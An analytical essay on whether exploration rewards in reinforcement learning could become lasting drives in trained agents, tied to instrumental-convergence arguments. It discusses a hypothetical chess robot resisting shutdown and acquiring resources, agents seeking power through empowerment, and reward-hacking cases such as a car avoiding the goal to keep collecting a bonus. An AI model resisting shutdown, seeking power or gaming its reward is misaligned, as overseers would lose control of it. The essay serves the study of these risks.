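# Whether exploration heuristics become lasting drives in bounded learned agents

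## What are the sample-efficiency reply and the counter-reply?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, its reward. Designers have repeatedly rewarded such programs for more than success at the task, including for visiting unfamiliar places, getting better at skills, and keeping many options open. Some people take this practice as evidence for a prediction made by writers on the risks of advanced AI, that capable agents of almost any kind would pursue knowledge and power because both help with almost any goal. The sample-efficiency reply is that the designers only wanted their programs to learn faster, so the practice is not evidence of what a capable agent would pursue. The counter-reply accepts that motive but argues that if every learner with limited memory and computing power needs such rewards, agents may permanently keep the resulting drives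 after training, as humans seem to have kept curiosity.

No single source contains the whole exchange. Engineers supply the premises of the reply in papers about speeding up learning, and parts of the counter-reply appear in essays, a book's online supplement and comments under a blog post.

### An agent in a maze

In one hypothetical maze, an agent must pass twenty forks to get from the entrance to the only exit. At each fork, one branch leads on and the other ends at a wall. Hitting a wall sends the agent back to the entrance. The agent earns one point for reaching the exit and nothing for anything else.

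The textbook vocabulary fits this case easily. In the terms of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, and its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses them, here which way to turn at each fork. The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. Learning means looking for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total,

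$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The point at the exit is the task reward, the signal that defines what the designer wants the agent to do. Many papers call it extrinsic reward. It comes rarely and late, and Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this difficulty the problem of delayed rewards.

Before the agent can repeat a good route, it has to find one by exploring, which means trying options whose results it does not yet know. An agent that turns at random gets through about once in $2^{20}$ attempts, a little over a million. Until then every attempt scores zero, whether it failed at the first fork or the twentieth. If the agent instead has a map of where it has been and a rule to head somewhere new, each failure rules out one of the twenty dead ends, so it reaches the exit by the twenty-first attempt at the latest.

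Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The rule about new places cut the number of attempts by a factor of roughly fifty thousand without changing the best route.

That rule is an exploration heuristic, a rule or bonus that makes a learner try uncertain options without calculating what the information is worth. An agent could in principle calculate the value of information, which is the expected gain in later reward from learning something before acting. This value is zero if what the agent learns would not change any later decision.

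### Three families of intrinsic reward

A designer can build a heuristic into a learner by paying for it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the usual recipe,

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i},$$

where $r_t^{e}$ is the task reward at time $t$, $r_t^{i}$ is an added *intrinsic reward* and $\beta$ sets how much the addition counts. With $\beta$ at zero the maze agent is back to its million attempts. With $\beta$ very large it may prefer wandering to leaving. Designers typically tune the number by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the choice can strongly affect how learning goes. The learning machinery itself needs no change. As Barto explains, the same algorithm can run on either kind of signal, so giving a program something like curiosity comes down to defining another reward.

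Curiosity rewards measure how new or surprising an observation is, or how much the agent learns from it. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) work through several versions in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*. A count-based bonus can equal $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for an observation the agent has already made $N$ times, so the bonus is 1 for the first sighting, 1/2 for the fourth and 1/10 for the hundredth. A prediction-error reward measures surprise. If the agent assigned an observation a probability of 1/8, the reward for seeing it is $-\log_2(1/8)$, or three bits. An information-gain reward measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about what sort of world it is in.

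Competence reward measures progress at reaching goals or acquiring skills. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes it from curiosity using the example of a place the agent has visited many times. The place is no longer novel, but the agent still receives a competence reward as long as it is getting faster or more reliable at reaching it. Barto's work aimed at competence in this sense, a broad stock of reusable skills for controlling an environment. He contrasts it with the view, which he associates with Jürgen Schmidhuber, that intrinsic motivation exists to build an accurate predictive model of the world.

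Control rewards measure how much influence the agent has over what happens next. The standard example is *empowerment*, which *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as drawing an agent towards states where it has the greatest control over future outcomes. Formally, empowerment is the largest mutual information the agent could create between its next $n$ actions and the observation that follows them, that is, how much the observation could reveal about which actions the agent took. In a maze where every move succeeds and every place looks different, this is the logarithm of the number of places the agent can reach in $n$ moves, so a spot with eight possible endpoints scores three bits and a dead end with two scores one.

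The reward categories overlap. Murphy groups empowerment with methods for choosing goals and designing curricula, and several systems use empowerment to discover skills, so it is both a control reward and a competence reward.

All three are proxies for useful exploration, and an agent can maximise a proxy without exploring usefully. Viteri and colleagues show this in a small environment where the agent permanently chooses one of two modes at startup. Inspection reveals whether an alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display switched off. Play keeps the display responding to button presses with partly random digits and with colours that follow a rule the agent already knows, so it teaches the agent nothing about its world. Yet the best policies under empowerment and two prediction-based rewards skip inspection, as does the best policy under the count-based bonus once the scoring period reaches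 64 steps. Viteri and colleagues also prove that intrinsic rewards produce the best possible exploration under certain conditions.

### Instrumental convergence and the claim of corroboration

Steve Omohundro gave a different argument for why agents would seek knowledge and power. In a March 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he asked the audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so allowing that would be very bad by its own measure. It also has reason to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, because these would help it play, as they would help with nearly any other goal. Self-protection and acquisitiveness both follow from the goal of playing chess and enough ability to plan, without anyone programming them in. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), the paper behind the talk, describes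 such tendencies as present in sufficiently advanced systems "unless explicitly counteracted".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he presents it as the thesis that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He covers information under cognitive enhancement. Bostrom writes that agents will tend to value many kinds of information as a means, but an agent need not value knowledge for its own sake, and one with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), grants the thesis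 some truth but doubts its predictive use. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes many ways to resist the larger argument that leads from the thesis to catastrophe.

Bostrom also disliked Omohundro's word "drive". He points out that people do not normally have a drive to file their tax returns, though filing is a fairly convergent means for anyone who wants to stay out of trouble. This matters here because the counter-reply is about drives in the ordinary sense, meaning dispositions to pursue something for its own sake, even when it no longer serves its original purpose. Omohundro's chess robot has only one such drive, which is to play chess.

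The supposed corroboration comes from comparing the two literatures. Barto traces artificial relatives of curiosity from AM, a 1976 program that Douglas Lenat guided with rules of "interestingness", to Schmidhuber's curiosity rewards and Richard Sutton's exploration bonus, both from 1991. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a general measure that might help organisms survive whatever their circumstances. In his essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell explicitly connects the literatures, saying that Klyubin's group had already recognised the principle that Omohundro later applied to AI. According to Cannell, simple agents rewarded only for empowerment move to the centres of rooms, use keys, block lava and escape predators. He treats curiosity as a convergent subgoal of empowerment, because an agent that predicts the world better can steer it better.

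If researchers looking for an all-purpose reward keep arriving at knowledge, skill and control, then these are probably useful for nearly everything, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

### The sample-efficiency reply

The reply is that designers added these rewards to help agents learn tasks more efficiently, and their papers are consistent on this. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), a large part of the literature concerns exploration where task reward is sparse. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* explains that when reward is sparse and delayed, an agent gets little or no feedback about which behaviour leads to success. Even Barto, whose interest in competence came from psychology, defends it because an agent with a stock of skills learns new tasks more efficiently.

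Designers may also want to remove the bonus. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a weight on intrinsic reward that can shrink over time, and warns that a persistent bonus may pull the trained policy away from the best solution to the task.

An observation supports a thesis only to the extent that it would be more likely if the thesis were true than if it were false. A bonus for heading somewhere new would spare the maze agent its million attempts whether or not the instrumental convergence thesis is true. On this view, the popularity of such bonuses is therefore not evidence for or against instrumental convergence.

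A defender of the corroboration claim could answer that bonuses that help across many unrelated tasks look rather like convergent means as Bostrom defines them. The sample-efficiency reply must then rest on the fact that these bonuses help a learner that does not know where the reward is. A maze agent given a correct map of the maze would gain nothing from seeking novelty, whereas Bostrom's thesis concerns agents that can already reason from their goals to the means.

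Nate Soares, in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, makes a neighbouring point about motives. He separates three things that people run together under the word "curiosity":

- something that people value for its own sake, as part of what makes life fun;
- a drive that evolution used to produce certain adaptive behaviours in humans;
- a set of behaviours that help, in some contexts, with figuring out the world.

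Soares argues that an AI that achieves difficult things will probably need to notice when something surprises it and keep attending to it until it has an explanation. This does not imply that the AI will value curiosity for its own sake, and he suspects that it will not. He compares this to survival: an agent with no fear of death can still avoid trucks because it has worked out that it cannot fetch coffee if it is run over. Similarly, an agent can decide what to investigate by calculating the value of information, without valuing curiosity itself.

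One commenter under the post disagreed, and expected powerful minds to have curiosity drives by default unless their makers worked hard to prevent it. The commenter granted that a superintelligence can plan its way to curious behaviour, but asked, "how do you get there?" An agent must learn a great deal before it can reason that it ought to investigate a surprise. The commenter argued that curiosity drives are a very effective way to learn it, because they supplement the reward signal and let an agent improve through free self-play.

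### The counter-reply in five steps

The comment contains the beginnings of the counter-reply, but the argument takes five steps to get from "a young agent needs curiosity" to "a mature agent is dangerous because of it". Because doubts about the steps compound, someone who gave each one an 80 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones true, would give the conclusion a chance of about 33 per cent.

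1. Bounded learners need exploration heuristics. A bounded learner is one whose memory, planning, model or lifetime is too limited for it to behave optimally. To calculate the value of information exactly, an agent must consider what each discovery might be and how it would change every later decision. Even the toy maze has $2^{20}$ possible layouts. A learner that cannot do the sum must explore by some cheaper rule.

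2. Selection can favour making exploration a goal. Suppose that a designer, or evolution, compares many limited agents by how often they reach the exits of many mazes, and can vary what each agent finds rewarding. The winner may be an agent that finds new places rewarding in themselves, even though the comparison counts only exits.

3. Training can place that goal in the agent itself. A bonus belongs to the training process, and the designer can delete it. Internalisation is the process by which something useful in training becomes a drive of the trained agent, so that its own learned decision-making treats unseen rooms as worth reaching. A bonus may not even be necessary. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), observe that seeking power often leads to useful outcomes which training rewards, and the same could hold for seeking knowledge.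 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think a superintelligence would most likely do without curiosity, allow in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a supplement to their book on superintelligence, that language models may get instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values "just like humans did".

4. The goal outlasts its use. Put the trained agent in a second maze, with the exit in plain view and no bonus on offer. If exploration was only ever a means, the agent walks out. If it has become a drive, the agent turns aside to look into the other corridors and gives up task reward to do it. Another commenter on Soares's post described the human version, with survival in the place of exploration: evolution may have installed the aversion to death for the sake of offspring, but a million offspring would not make the commenter content to die.

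5. A lasting goal of this kind is dangerous. An agent that investigates as a means has a reason to stop once further answers would change nothing it does. An agent with a drive to investigate, or to keep its options open, lacks that reason, and there is always more to find out and more to control. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) takes up this possibility for AIXI, an idealised agent that exists only as mathematics. Earlier accounts derived power-seeking from the pursuit of final reward. Here the argument is that an agent which acts to reduce its uncertainty and preserve its options will acquire power as a direct result, even when power brings no immediate advantage in reward. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments.

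## Does every bounded learner need a heuristic for exploring?

The maze with twenty forks is a version of the combination lock, a standard problem in reinforcement-learning theory. Each fork is a step of the lock, and an agent that chooses at random finds the full sequence about once in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, attempts.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the lock to show that ε-greedy exploration, which takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε, can fail badly. ε-greedy is merely slow when actions have no delayed consequences, but in the lock its losses grow exponentially with the number of steps. This is because a method that never adjusts its exploration to what it has seen must guess the whole sequence at once.

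An agent that remembers its failures needs at most 21 attempts, as in the maze. It guesses wrong at half the steps on average, so its average is 11 attempts. With forty steps, random play needs about a trillion attempts, while the agent that remembers needs at most 41.

The lock therefore shows that a learner has to explore systematically. Whether it has to be curious is a separate matter.

### Exploring without curiosity

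In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) use a harder version of the lock problem, in which exploring can lower the agent's reward. A boat starts at the top left of a grid with $N$ rows and sinks one row per move, going left or right each time. Each move right along the diagonal gives a reward of $-0.01/N$. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to hold treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth $-1$, and the boat reaches it only by moving right every time. The agent must also learn which of its two actions means "right" in each cell. With fifty rows, random play would need more than a quadrillion attempts to reach the chest.

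Osband and colleagues compare several rules on this problem:

| Rule | What the agent does | Attempts needed to learn the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pure exploitation | Avoids the chest, which is worth zero on average and costs something to reach | Never learns it |
| Myopic exploration | Also values what the next move will teach, but stops once the next move right would teach nothing | Never learns it |
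| Random dithering, such as ε-greedy | Reaches the chest only by a lucky run | Grows as $2^N$ |
| Optimism | Assumes there is treasure until it learns otherwise, and heads for it | Grows in proportion to $N$ |
| Random sampling of beliefs | Picks one plausible guess before each attempt and acts as if it were true | Grows in proportion to $N$ |

Both rules that work take the agent through a series of penalized, uninformative moves to a place where it can learn something. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration. Neither rule gives the agent a preference for information. The optimistic agent pursues treasure it expects to find, but half the time there is none.

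A curiosity reward can also produce deep exploration if the agent counts future bonuses when it judges present actions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* analyses one such algorithm, UCB-VI, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. Because the algorithm works its estimates backwards from the last step, an untried action deep in the lock raises the value of the first step. The algorithm's losses grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The same work also gives an algorithm that needs no optimism bonus. It assembles a set of policies that together reach every part of the environment, then picks among them at random, favouring those that seem likely to lose little reward. Its guarantee is somewhat weaker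 but still polynomial.

All of these rules, and ε-greedy too, count as exploration heuristics in the broad sense, since none of them calculates what information is worth. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) observed that simple random methods remained the most common in practice, partly because they assume so little about the task. Under this broad definition, "every bounded learner needs an exploration heuristic" is close to "every bounded learner has to try things", which is easy to grant. The counter-reply needs the stronger claim that every bounded learner needs a heuristic that could plausibly turn into a drive.

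### Planning over one's own knowledge

An ideal learner would need no heuristic at all. The usual model of one is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. In an ordinary decision process a state might be "at fork 7". In the Bayes-adaptive version it is "at fork 7, having found that left is wrong at forks 2 and 5". Each state pairs the physical situation $s_t$ with the agent's whole history $h_t$. The agent starts with a probability $p(M)$ for each world $M$ it might be in and updates these as it goes, so the reward it expects from an action is

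$$\bar R(\langle s_t,h_t\rangle,a)=\mathbb{E}_{p(M\mid h_t)}\big[R(s_t,a)\big].$$

Each action changes what the agent knows as well as where it is. A policy that maximises total expected reward in this process is *Bayes-optimal*, and it explores exactly as much as maximising that reward requires.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, next to a bush that has a one-in-ten chance of being better food. Some simple numbers make the calculation concrete. Suppose that the weed provides 1 unit of food a day, a good bush 5 and a bad bush none, and that the walk takes a day each way. A caterpillar with 30 days to live eats 30 units if it stays put. If it goes to look, it has a 10 per cent chance of 29 days on the good bush, and a 90 per cent chance of losing three days and eating weed for the other 27:

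$$0.1\times 145+0.9\times 27=38.8.$$

It should go. With only five days to live, the same calculation gives 3.8 units for going and 5 for staying, so it should stay. The two options break even at eight days.

The trip is worth making because the caterpillar can act on what it finds, and curiosity is not part of the calculation. More generally, according to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future reward.

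A Bayes-optimal learner may die without learning which policy is best, as the five-day caterpillar does. Theorists often require an algorithm to find the best policy eventually. In an earlier version of their work, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) remark that algorithms that meet this requirement "may well be over-exploring".

An exact solution has to sum over too many possible futures. In a small world with ten states and two actions, where any action might lead to any state, each step has twenty possible continuations, so looking ten steps ahead means considering $20^{10}$ sequences, about ten trillion. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the number of knowledge states grows exponentially with the planning horizon. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) calls the exact solution intractable "even for tiny state spaces", because there may be infinitely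 many possible beliefs and predicting each step requires averaging over all of them.

The combination lock is a misleading example here because its exact solution is trivial. Its layouts are all equally likely and its steps come in a fixed order, so the learner only has to follow the steps it knows and then guess. Osband and colleagues point out that their version has a similarly simple optimal rule, and that this rule does not carry over to other problems.

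A bounded learner in a rich environment cannot calculate the value of information exactly, but it can still estimate it. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes a planner that samples possible worlds and simulates its own future in them. With enough samples, it comes arbitrarily close to Bayes-optimal, and it handled a problem with infinitely many states. Such planners are approximate, and *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says that most of the field's planning methods rely on approximations or heuristics. But an agent that explores because of the estimated value of information is treating knowledge as a means, even if its estimate is poor.

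### How a bonus stands in for the calculation

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms do not compute even the rough estimate. Lidayan and colleagues show that several common ones, including policy-gradient methods and Q-learning, behave approximately as if their current beliefs were final, and call such learners *certainty-equivalent*.

A certainty-equivalent caterpillar with 30 days can compare three plans. It can stay on the weed for 30 units, move to the bush permanently for an expected 14.5, or visit the bush and come back whatever it finds, for 27.5. The best plan is to visit the bush and then decide whether to stay there, but the caterpillar doesn't consider this plan because it doesn't expect to learn anything, so it stays on the weed.

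With a bonus of 3 units for a first look at the bush, the total for visiting and coming back rises to 30.5, so the caterpillar sets off. Once there, it knows what the bush is worth and chooses correctly. The bonus corrects the decision without anyone calculating the value of information. But it is a crude fix, because the same 3 units also send out the caterpillar with five days to live, which loses 1.2 units on average by going.

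To say which bonuses correct which mistakes, Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state into two parts:

$$V^*(s_t,h_t)=\underbrace{V^*(s_t,h_t)-V^*(s_t,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}}+\underbrace{V^*(s_t,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

Here $h_0$ stands for what the agent knew at the outset. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing, and the value of information is what the agent's experience has added. Suppose an agent is at the start of the lock with one attempt left. Without experience, its chance of success is one in 1,048,576, which is the value of opportunity. If it already knows the first ten steps, its chance is one in 1,024, and nearly all of that is the value of information. Knowing the last ten steps as well would make success certain. A count-based bonus would have given about the same reward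 for learning each half of the lock, although learning the second half adds almost all the value.

Rewards for surprise, rarely visited states, information gain and varied skills all point towards the value of information. A reward for getting closer to a known goal points towards the value of opportunity. Empowerment does some of both, as Lidayan and colleagues show by writing it as

$$I(s';a\mid s)=H(a\mid s)-H(a\mid s,s').$$

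The first term grows with the variety of the agent's actions, which encourages experiment. The second penalises situations where the outcome no longer reveals what the agent did, such as being caught by a predator. This explains why agents rewarded for empowerment in earlier experiments shut themselves in a tiny corner to escape lava or pursuers, although a corner normally offers fewer options than the middle of a room.

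A bonus that imitates the value of information can also corrupt the final behaviour. Lidayan and colleagues prove that one class of bonuses never misleads an ideal learner. Let $\phi(h)$ be any score for the agent's history, such as the number of different places it has visited, and pay the agent for changes in the score:

$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1}),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Over a lifetime the payments cancel in pairs and leave a constant that no behaviour can alter, so whatever was the best way to learn before the bonus is still the best with it. For any bonus outside this class, there is some environment in which it leads even an optimal learner astray. A second theorem covers ordinary training. If the score can only rise and has a ceiling, the bonus eventually stops affecting which policy is best, except by a negligible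 amount.

One experiment used a machine with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. With a bonus based on how many different levers it had tried so far, a standard deep-learning agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, and still settled on the rewarding one. With a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, it kept switching between the rewarding lever and useless ones. In Mountain Car, a game in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, a simple reward for distance from the bottom led the car to avoid the finish so it could keep collecting the reward.

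This supports the main point of the sample-efficiency reply. The bonuses make up for the algorithms' failure to account for the value of information, and a learner that accounted for it would not need them. This also supports the first premise of the counter-reply, at least for the algorithms most people use.

Another of their experiments complicates that premise. An outer training process adjusted a small recurrent network over many two-armed gambling problems. In each problem, one arm paid out 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, and the network had ten pulls. Even without a bonus, networks trained this way gradually learned to stop sampling too much. The task reward covered all ten pulls, so an early pull that revealed the better arm raised the total, and training could reinforce it for that reason alone. A designer can thus get exploration from task reward by training across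 many problems, but only if the outer process happens to produce useful exploration often enough to reinforce it. A million-to-one lock would still be difficult for this reason.

### Montezuma's Revenge and since

The best-known practical case is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To leave the first room, a player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to a door. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) compared the same agent with and without an exploration bonus. After 50 million frames of play, the agent had reached 15 rooms with the bonus and two without it.

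Later work confirmed that bonuses helped but suggested that the choice of bonus mattered less than it had seemed. In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), all the bonuses performed about equally well on the standard game and comfortably beat a strong agent without one. However, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that most intrinsic-reward methods still fail to score at all, and that its own reward for learning progress began to work within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for a popular rival.

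People have also found ways around the problem. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* describes an agent that starts each attempt from a point partway through a recording of human play. In the maze, an agent that starts at the last fork finds the exit in about two random attempts. If it then starts one fork earlier and keeps what it learned, it needs about two more. After about forty attempts it can complete the whole maze without a bonus or a million failures, although a human has to complete the maze first.

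Agents can also do well by training on a very large amount of experience, at least in games that give rewards along the way. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a fairly small network from scratch on a survival and dungeon game, using PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. After 20 billion steps it earned 71 per cent of the maximum return. Like other policy-gradient methods, PPO explores by dithering, which means taking partly random actions.

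### Copies, fleets and human data

The essayist Gwern argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that curiosity solves problems that animals have but machines may not. Kittens play because they have to learn to hunt before their lives depend on it. Nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into a kitten, and the genome is too small to hold everything the adult knows. But engineers can copy a robot cat's trained network straight into every new body, and if the network was trained on many slightly different bodies in simulation, it adapts to the new one within seconds or minutes.

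On this account, curiosity is useful only when the environment is unpredictable but learnable, and the agent can benefit from what it learns, remember it, and live long enough to make up for what it lost by exploring. If any of these conditions is missing, curiosity isn't useful, so training will not produce it. Gwern lists several substitutes for curiosity: existing data, especially the vast record of humans trying things; training in simulation; a large fleet that comes across enough cases by accident; and plain randomness.

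The most interesting substitute is a population that explores although none of its members is curious. Each agent acts on one hypothesis about the world until it succeeds or is destroyed, and the shared network learns from the result. The combination lock shows how this could work. Suppose 1,024 agents are each assigned a different sequence for the first ten steps. One gets through all ten, which reveals half the combination. In the second round, every agent repeats those ten steps and follows a different assigned sequence for the rest, and one opens the lock.

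It also used 2,048 attempts where one methodical agent would have needed at most 21. A fleet saves time and reduces the need for individual curiosity, but it can waste experience. Without coordination, adding agents helps much less. A million agents playing at random have about a 61 per cent chance of opening a twenty-step lock in one round, and about a one-in-a-million chance of opening a forty-step lock.

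Osband and colleagues, who helped develop this kind of sampling, describe it as near-optimal for some problems and say that other methods can be much more efficient when information has a more complicated structure. Gwern's claim that it is optimal at the level of the population is therefore too strong.

A recent case has some of the features that Gwern describes. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents into a new world with the single goal of defeating the game's final boss. The agents shared a memory and divided the work themselves. They succeeded after a little over 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. An agent loses little by dying when it comes back and its teammates can read what happened, so death can be a useful way to learn. The agents also started with a general-purpose model that had presumably been trained on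 a great deal of text about Minecraft, so human players had already done much of the exploring.

However, human data may bring human curiosity with it. *SENSEI* (2025) brings it in deliberately. It uses a vision-language model, trained on human images and text, to rank scenes by how interesting they are, and turns the ranking into a reward. The agent learns to predict this reward, heads for scenes it expects to be interesting, and then explores uncertain territory from there. So human data gives this agent a heuristic, although Gwern expected such data to make one unnecessary.

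Something similar might happen by accident. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) reports on an MIT study in which an agent with no set task invented games, built temples and investigated its surroundings. If the agent's model learned from human writing, the agent could be playing because people play. That would be consistent with Gwern's view that machines don't need to play, but it would weaken the inference that they won't.

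### Exploring and wanting to explore

The disagreement over whether every bounded learner needs a heuristic for exploring is easier to settle if we separate three claims: that exploration must happen somewhere, that the individual agent must do it, and that the agent must want to do it.

The claim that exploration must happen somewhere is hard to dispute. If nobody knows a lock's combination and nothing observable reveals it, someone has to try combinations. Gwern's substitutes are all consistent with this. Copying a trained network requires an earlier network that did the learning, and a recording of human play requires a human who explored.

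Whether an agent must explore for itself depends on whether its problem is new. Others may already have done the exploring for hunting, walking or a well-documented game, but not for a situation that no one has met before. ARC-AGI-3 tests how agents handle such situations, using a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind it, keeps some of the games hidden so that developers cannot train on them, and a player may have to discover even the objective. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with members of the public. In a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. So a model trained on a great deal of human data still explores for itself when it has to, and does so efficiently. Copying and pooling can reduce the need for individual exploration, but an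 agent that is supposed to handle new situations will still need to be able to explore.

None of this shows that the agent must want to explore. We cannot tell from an action count whether GPT-6 Astra investigates a strange object because the answer will help it win or because strange objects attract it. The theory shows that both are possible. Gwern describes a trained agent that might look curious to a casual observer while it places "zero intrinsic value on information", and the caterpillar that looks before it decides is such an agent. Bounded learners that explore through optimism or by sampling from their beliefs also explore well without valuing knowledge for its own sake.

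The first step of the counter-reply therefore holds only in a weaker form. A bounded learner in an unfamiliar world needs some shortcut for exploring, and making exploration rewarding in itself is one of several that work. Designers or evolution could still favour this shortcut if it gives a limited agent better results than the others, and simulations of optimal rewards can test when it does.

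## When does it pay to make exploration a goal in itself?

A designer could test whether rewarding exploration helps by building many copies of the same limited learner, giving each a different reward, and seeing which get the most done. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues did this with simulated animals looking for food. They scored each animal only on how much it ate, but allowed rewards for other things as well. The animals that ate most had rewards that also favoured opening boxes, or doing things they had not done for a while.

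### The optimal reward problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one signal for two jobs: the designer judges the agent by it, and the agent learns from it. The optimal reward problem separates them. The designer keeps a fixed measure of success, which Singh and colleagues call fitness by analogy with evolution, and is free to choose the reward that the agent learns from. For an agent $A$, the optimal reward is

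$$r_A^{*}=\arg\max_{r_A\in\mathcal{R}_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r_A),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the history of one life, everything the agent observed and did, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life, such as the number of meals. The history depends on the environment $E$, drawn from a range of environments $P$, and on the reward $r_A$ the agent learned from. The formula picks the reward in the available set $\mathcal{R}_A$ that gives the highest average fitness over many lives and environments.

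The optimal reward for an agent depends on its learning method, memory and lifespan. If any of these changes, a different reward may be optimal.

The formula contains two searches, one inside the other. The outer search compares rewards across many lives. In the inner search, the agent learns which behaviour earns the most of whatever reward it has. Singh and colleagues expected the outer search to capture what all the environments have in common and the inner search to capture what is specific to each. With mazes, the outer search would supply the preference for new places, and each agent would learn the turns of its own maze.

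If the set of rewards includes one for fitness alone, the optimal reward by definition does at least as well as that one. The experiments were about when it does better.

### Opening boxes before there is any food

In the first experiment, the agent lives on a grid of 36 squares that barriers divide into four rooms. Two of the four corners hold a box each, so there are six possible layouts. When the agent opens a box that contains food, it must eat at the next step or the food escapes. An open box has a 10 per cent chance of shutting at each step. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step.

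The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each situation, and it explores by sometimes taking a random action (ε-greedy exploration). Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and box positions. They ran the search under two conditions. In one, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so nothing an agent did during that half could raise its fitness at the time.

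In both conditions, the best reward beat every reward that paid only for eating. These were the winning values:

| Situation | Food throughout life | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, opening a box while the other is open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, opening a box while the other is shut | 0.1 | −0.01 |
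| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open and one shut | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes shut | −0.02 | −0.05 |

When food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life, opening a box never earned a positive reward, only a smaller penalty (0.01) than being hungry in any other situation (0.05). That difference was enough for the agent to learn the way to the boxes during the foodless half and run back and forth opening them, so it was ready when the food appeared.

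The habit remained useful afterwards. An open box takes ten steps on average to shut, and walking between the boxes takes fewer than ten on average, so an agent that goes back and forth usually eats more than one that waits. Agents with the best eating-only reward mostly waited beside one box until it shut. But a reward could also favour the boxes too much. With some of the 54,000 rewards, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time than agents with the best reward did, and neglected to eat.

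The best of the eating-only rewards included a small penalty for every hungry step, which made untried actions look better than tried ones. Without the penalty, rewards for eating alone did much worse. The penalty produces a form of optimism, one of the heuristics that allowed Osband and colleagues' boat to explore well. So the box-opening reward beat a learner that already had a good exploration heuristic.

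The winning reward function is closer to a taste for playing with boxes than to curiosity, because the reward for opening a box does not fall as the box becomes familiar. The reward functions in this search could not express novelty, so the second experiment added a way to do so.

### A bird that forgets where it has looked

A simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors that join at the left. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, another worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when both are on the same square. Its fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

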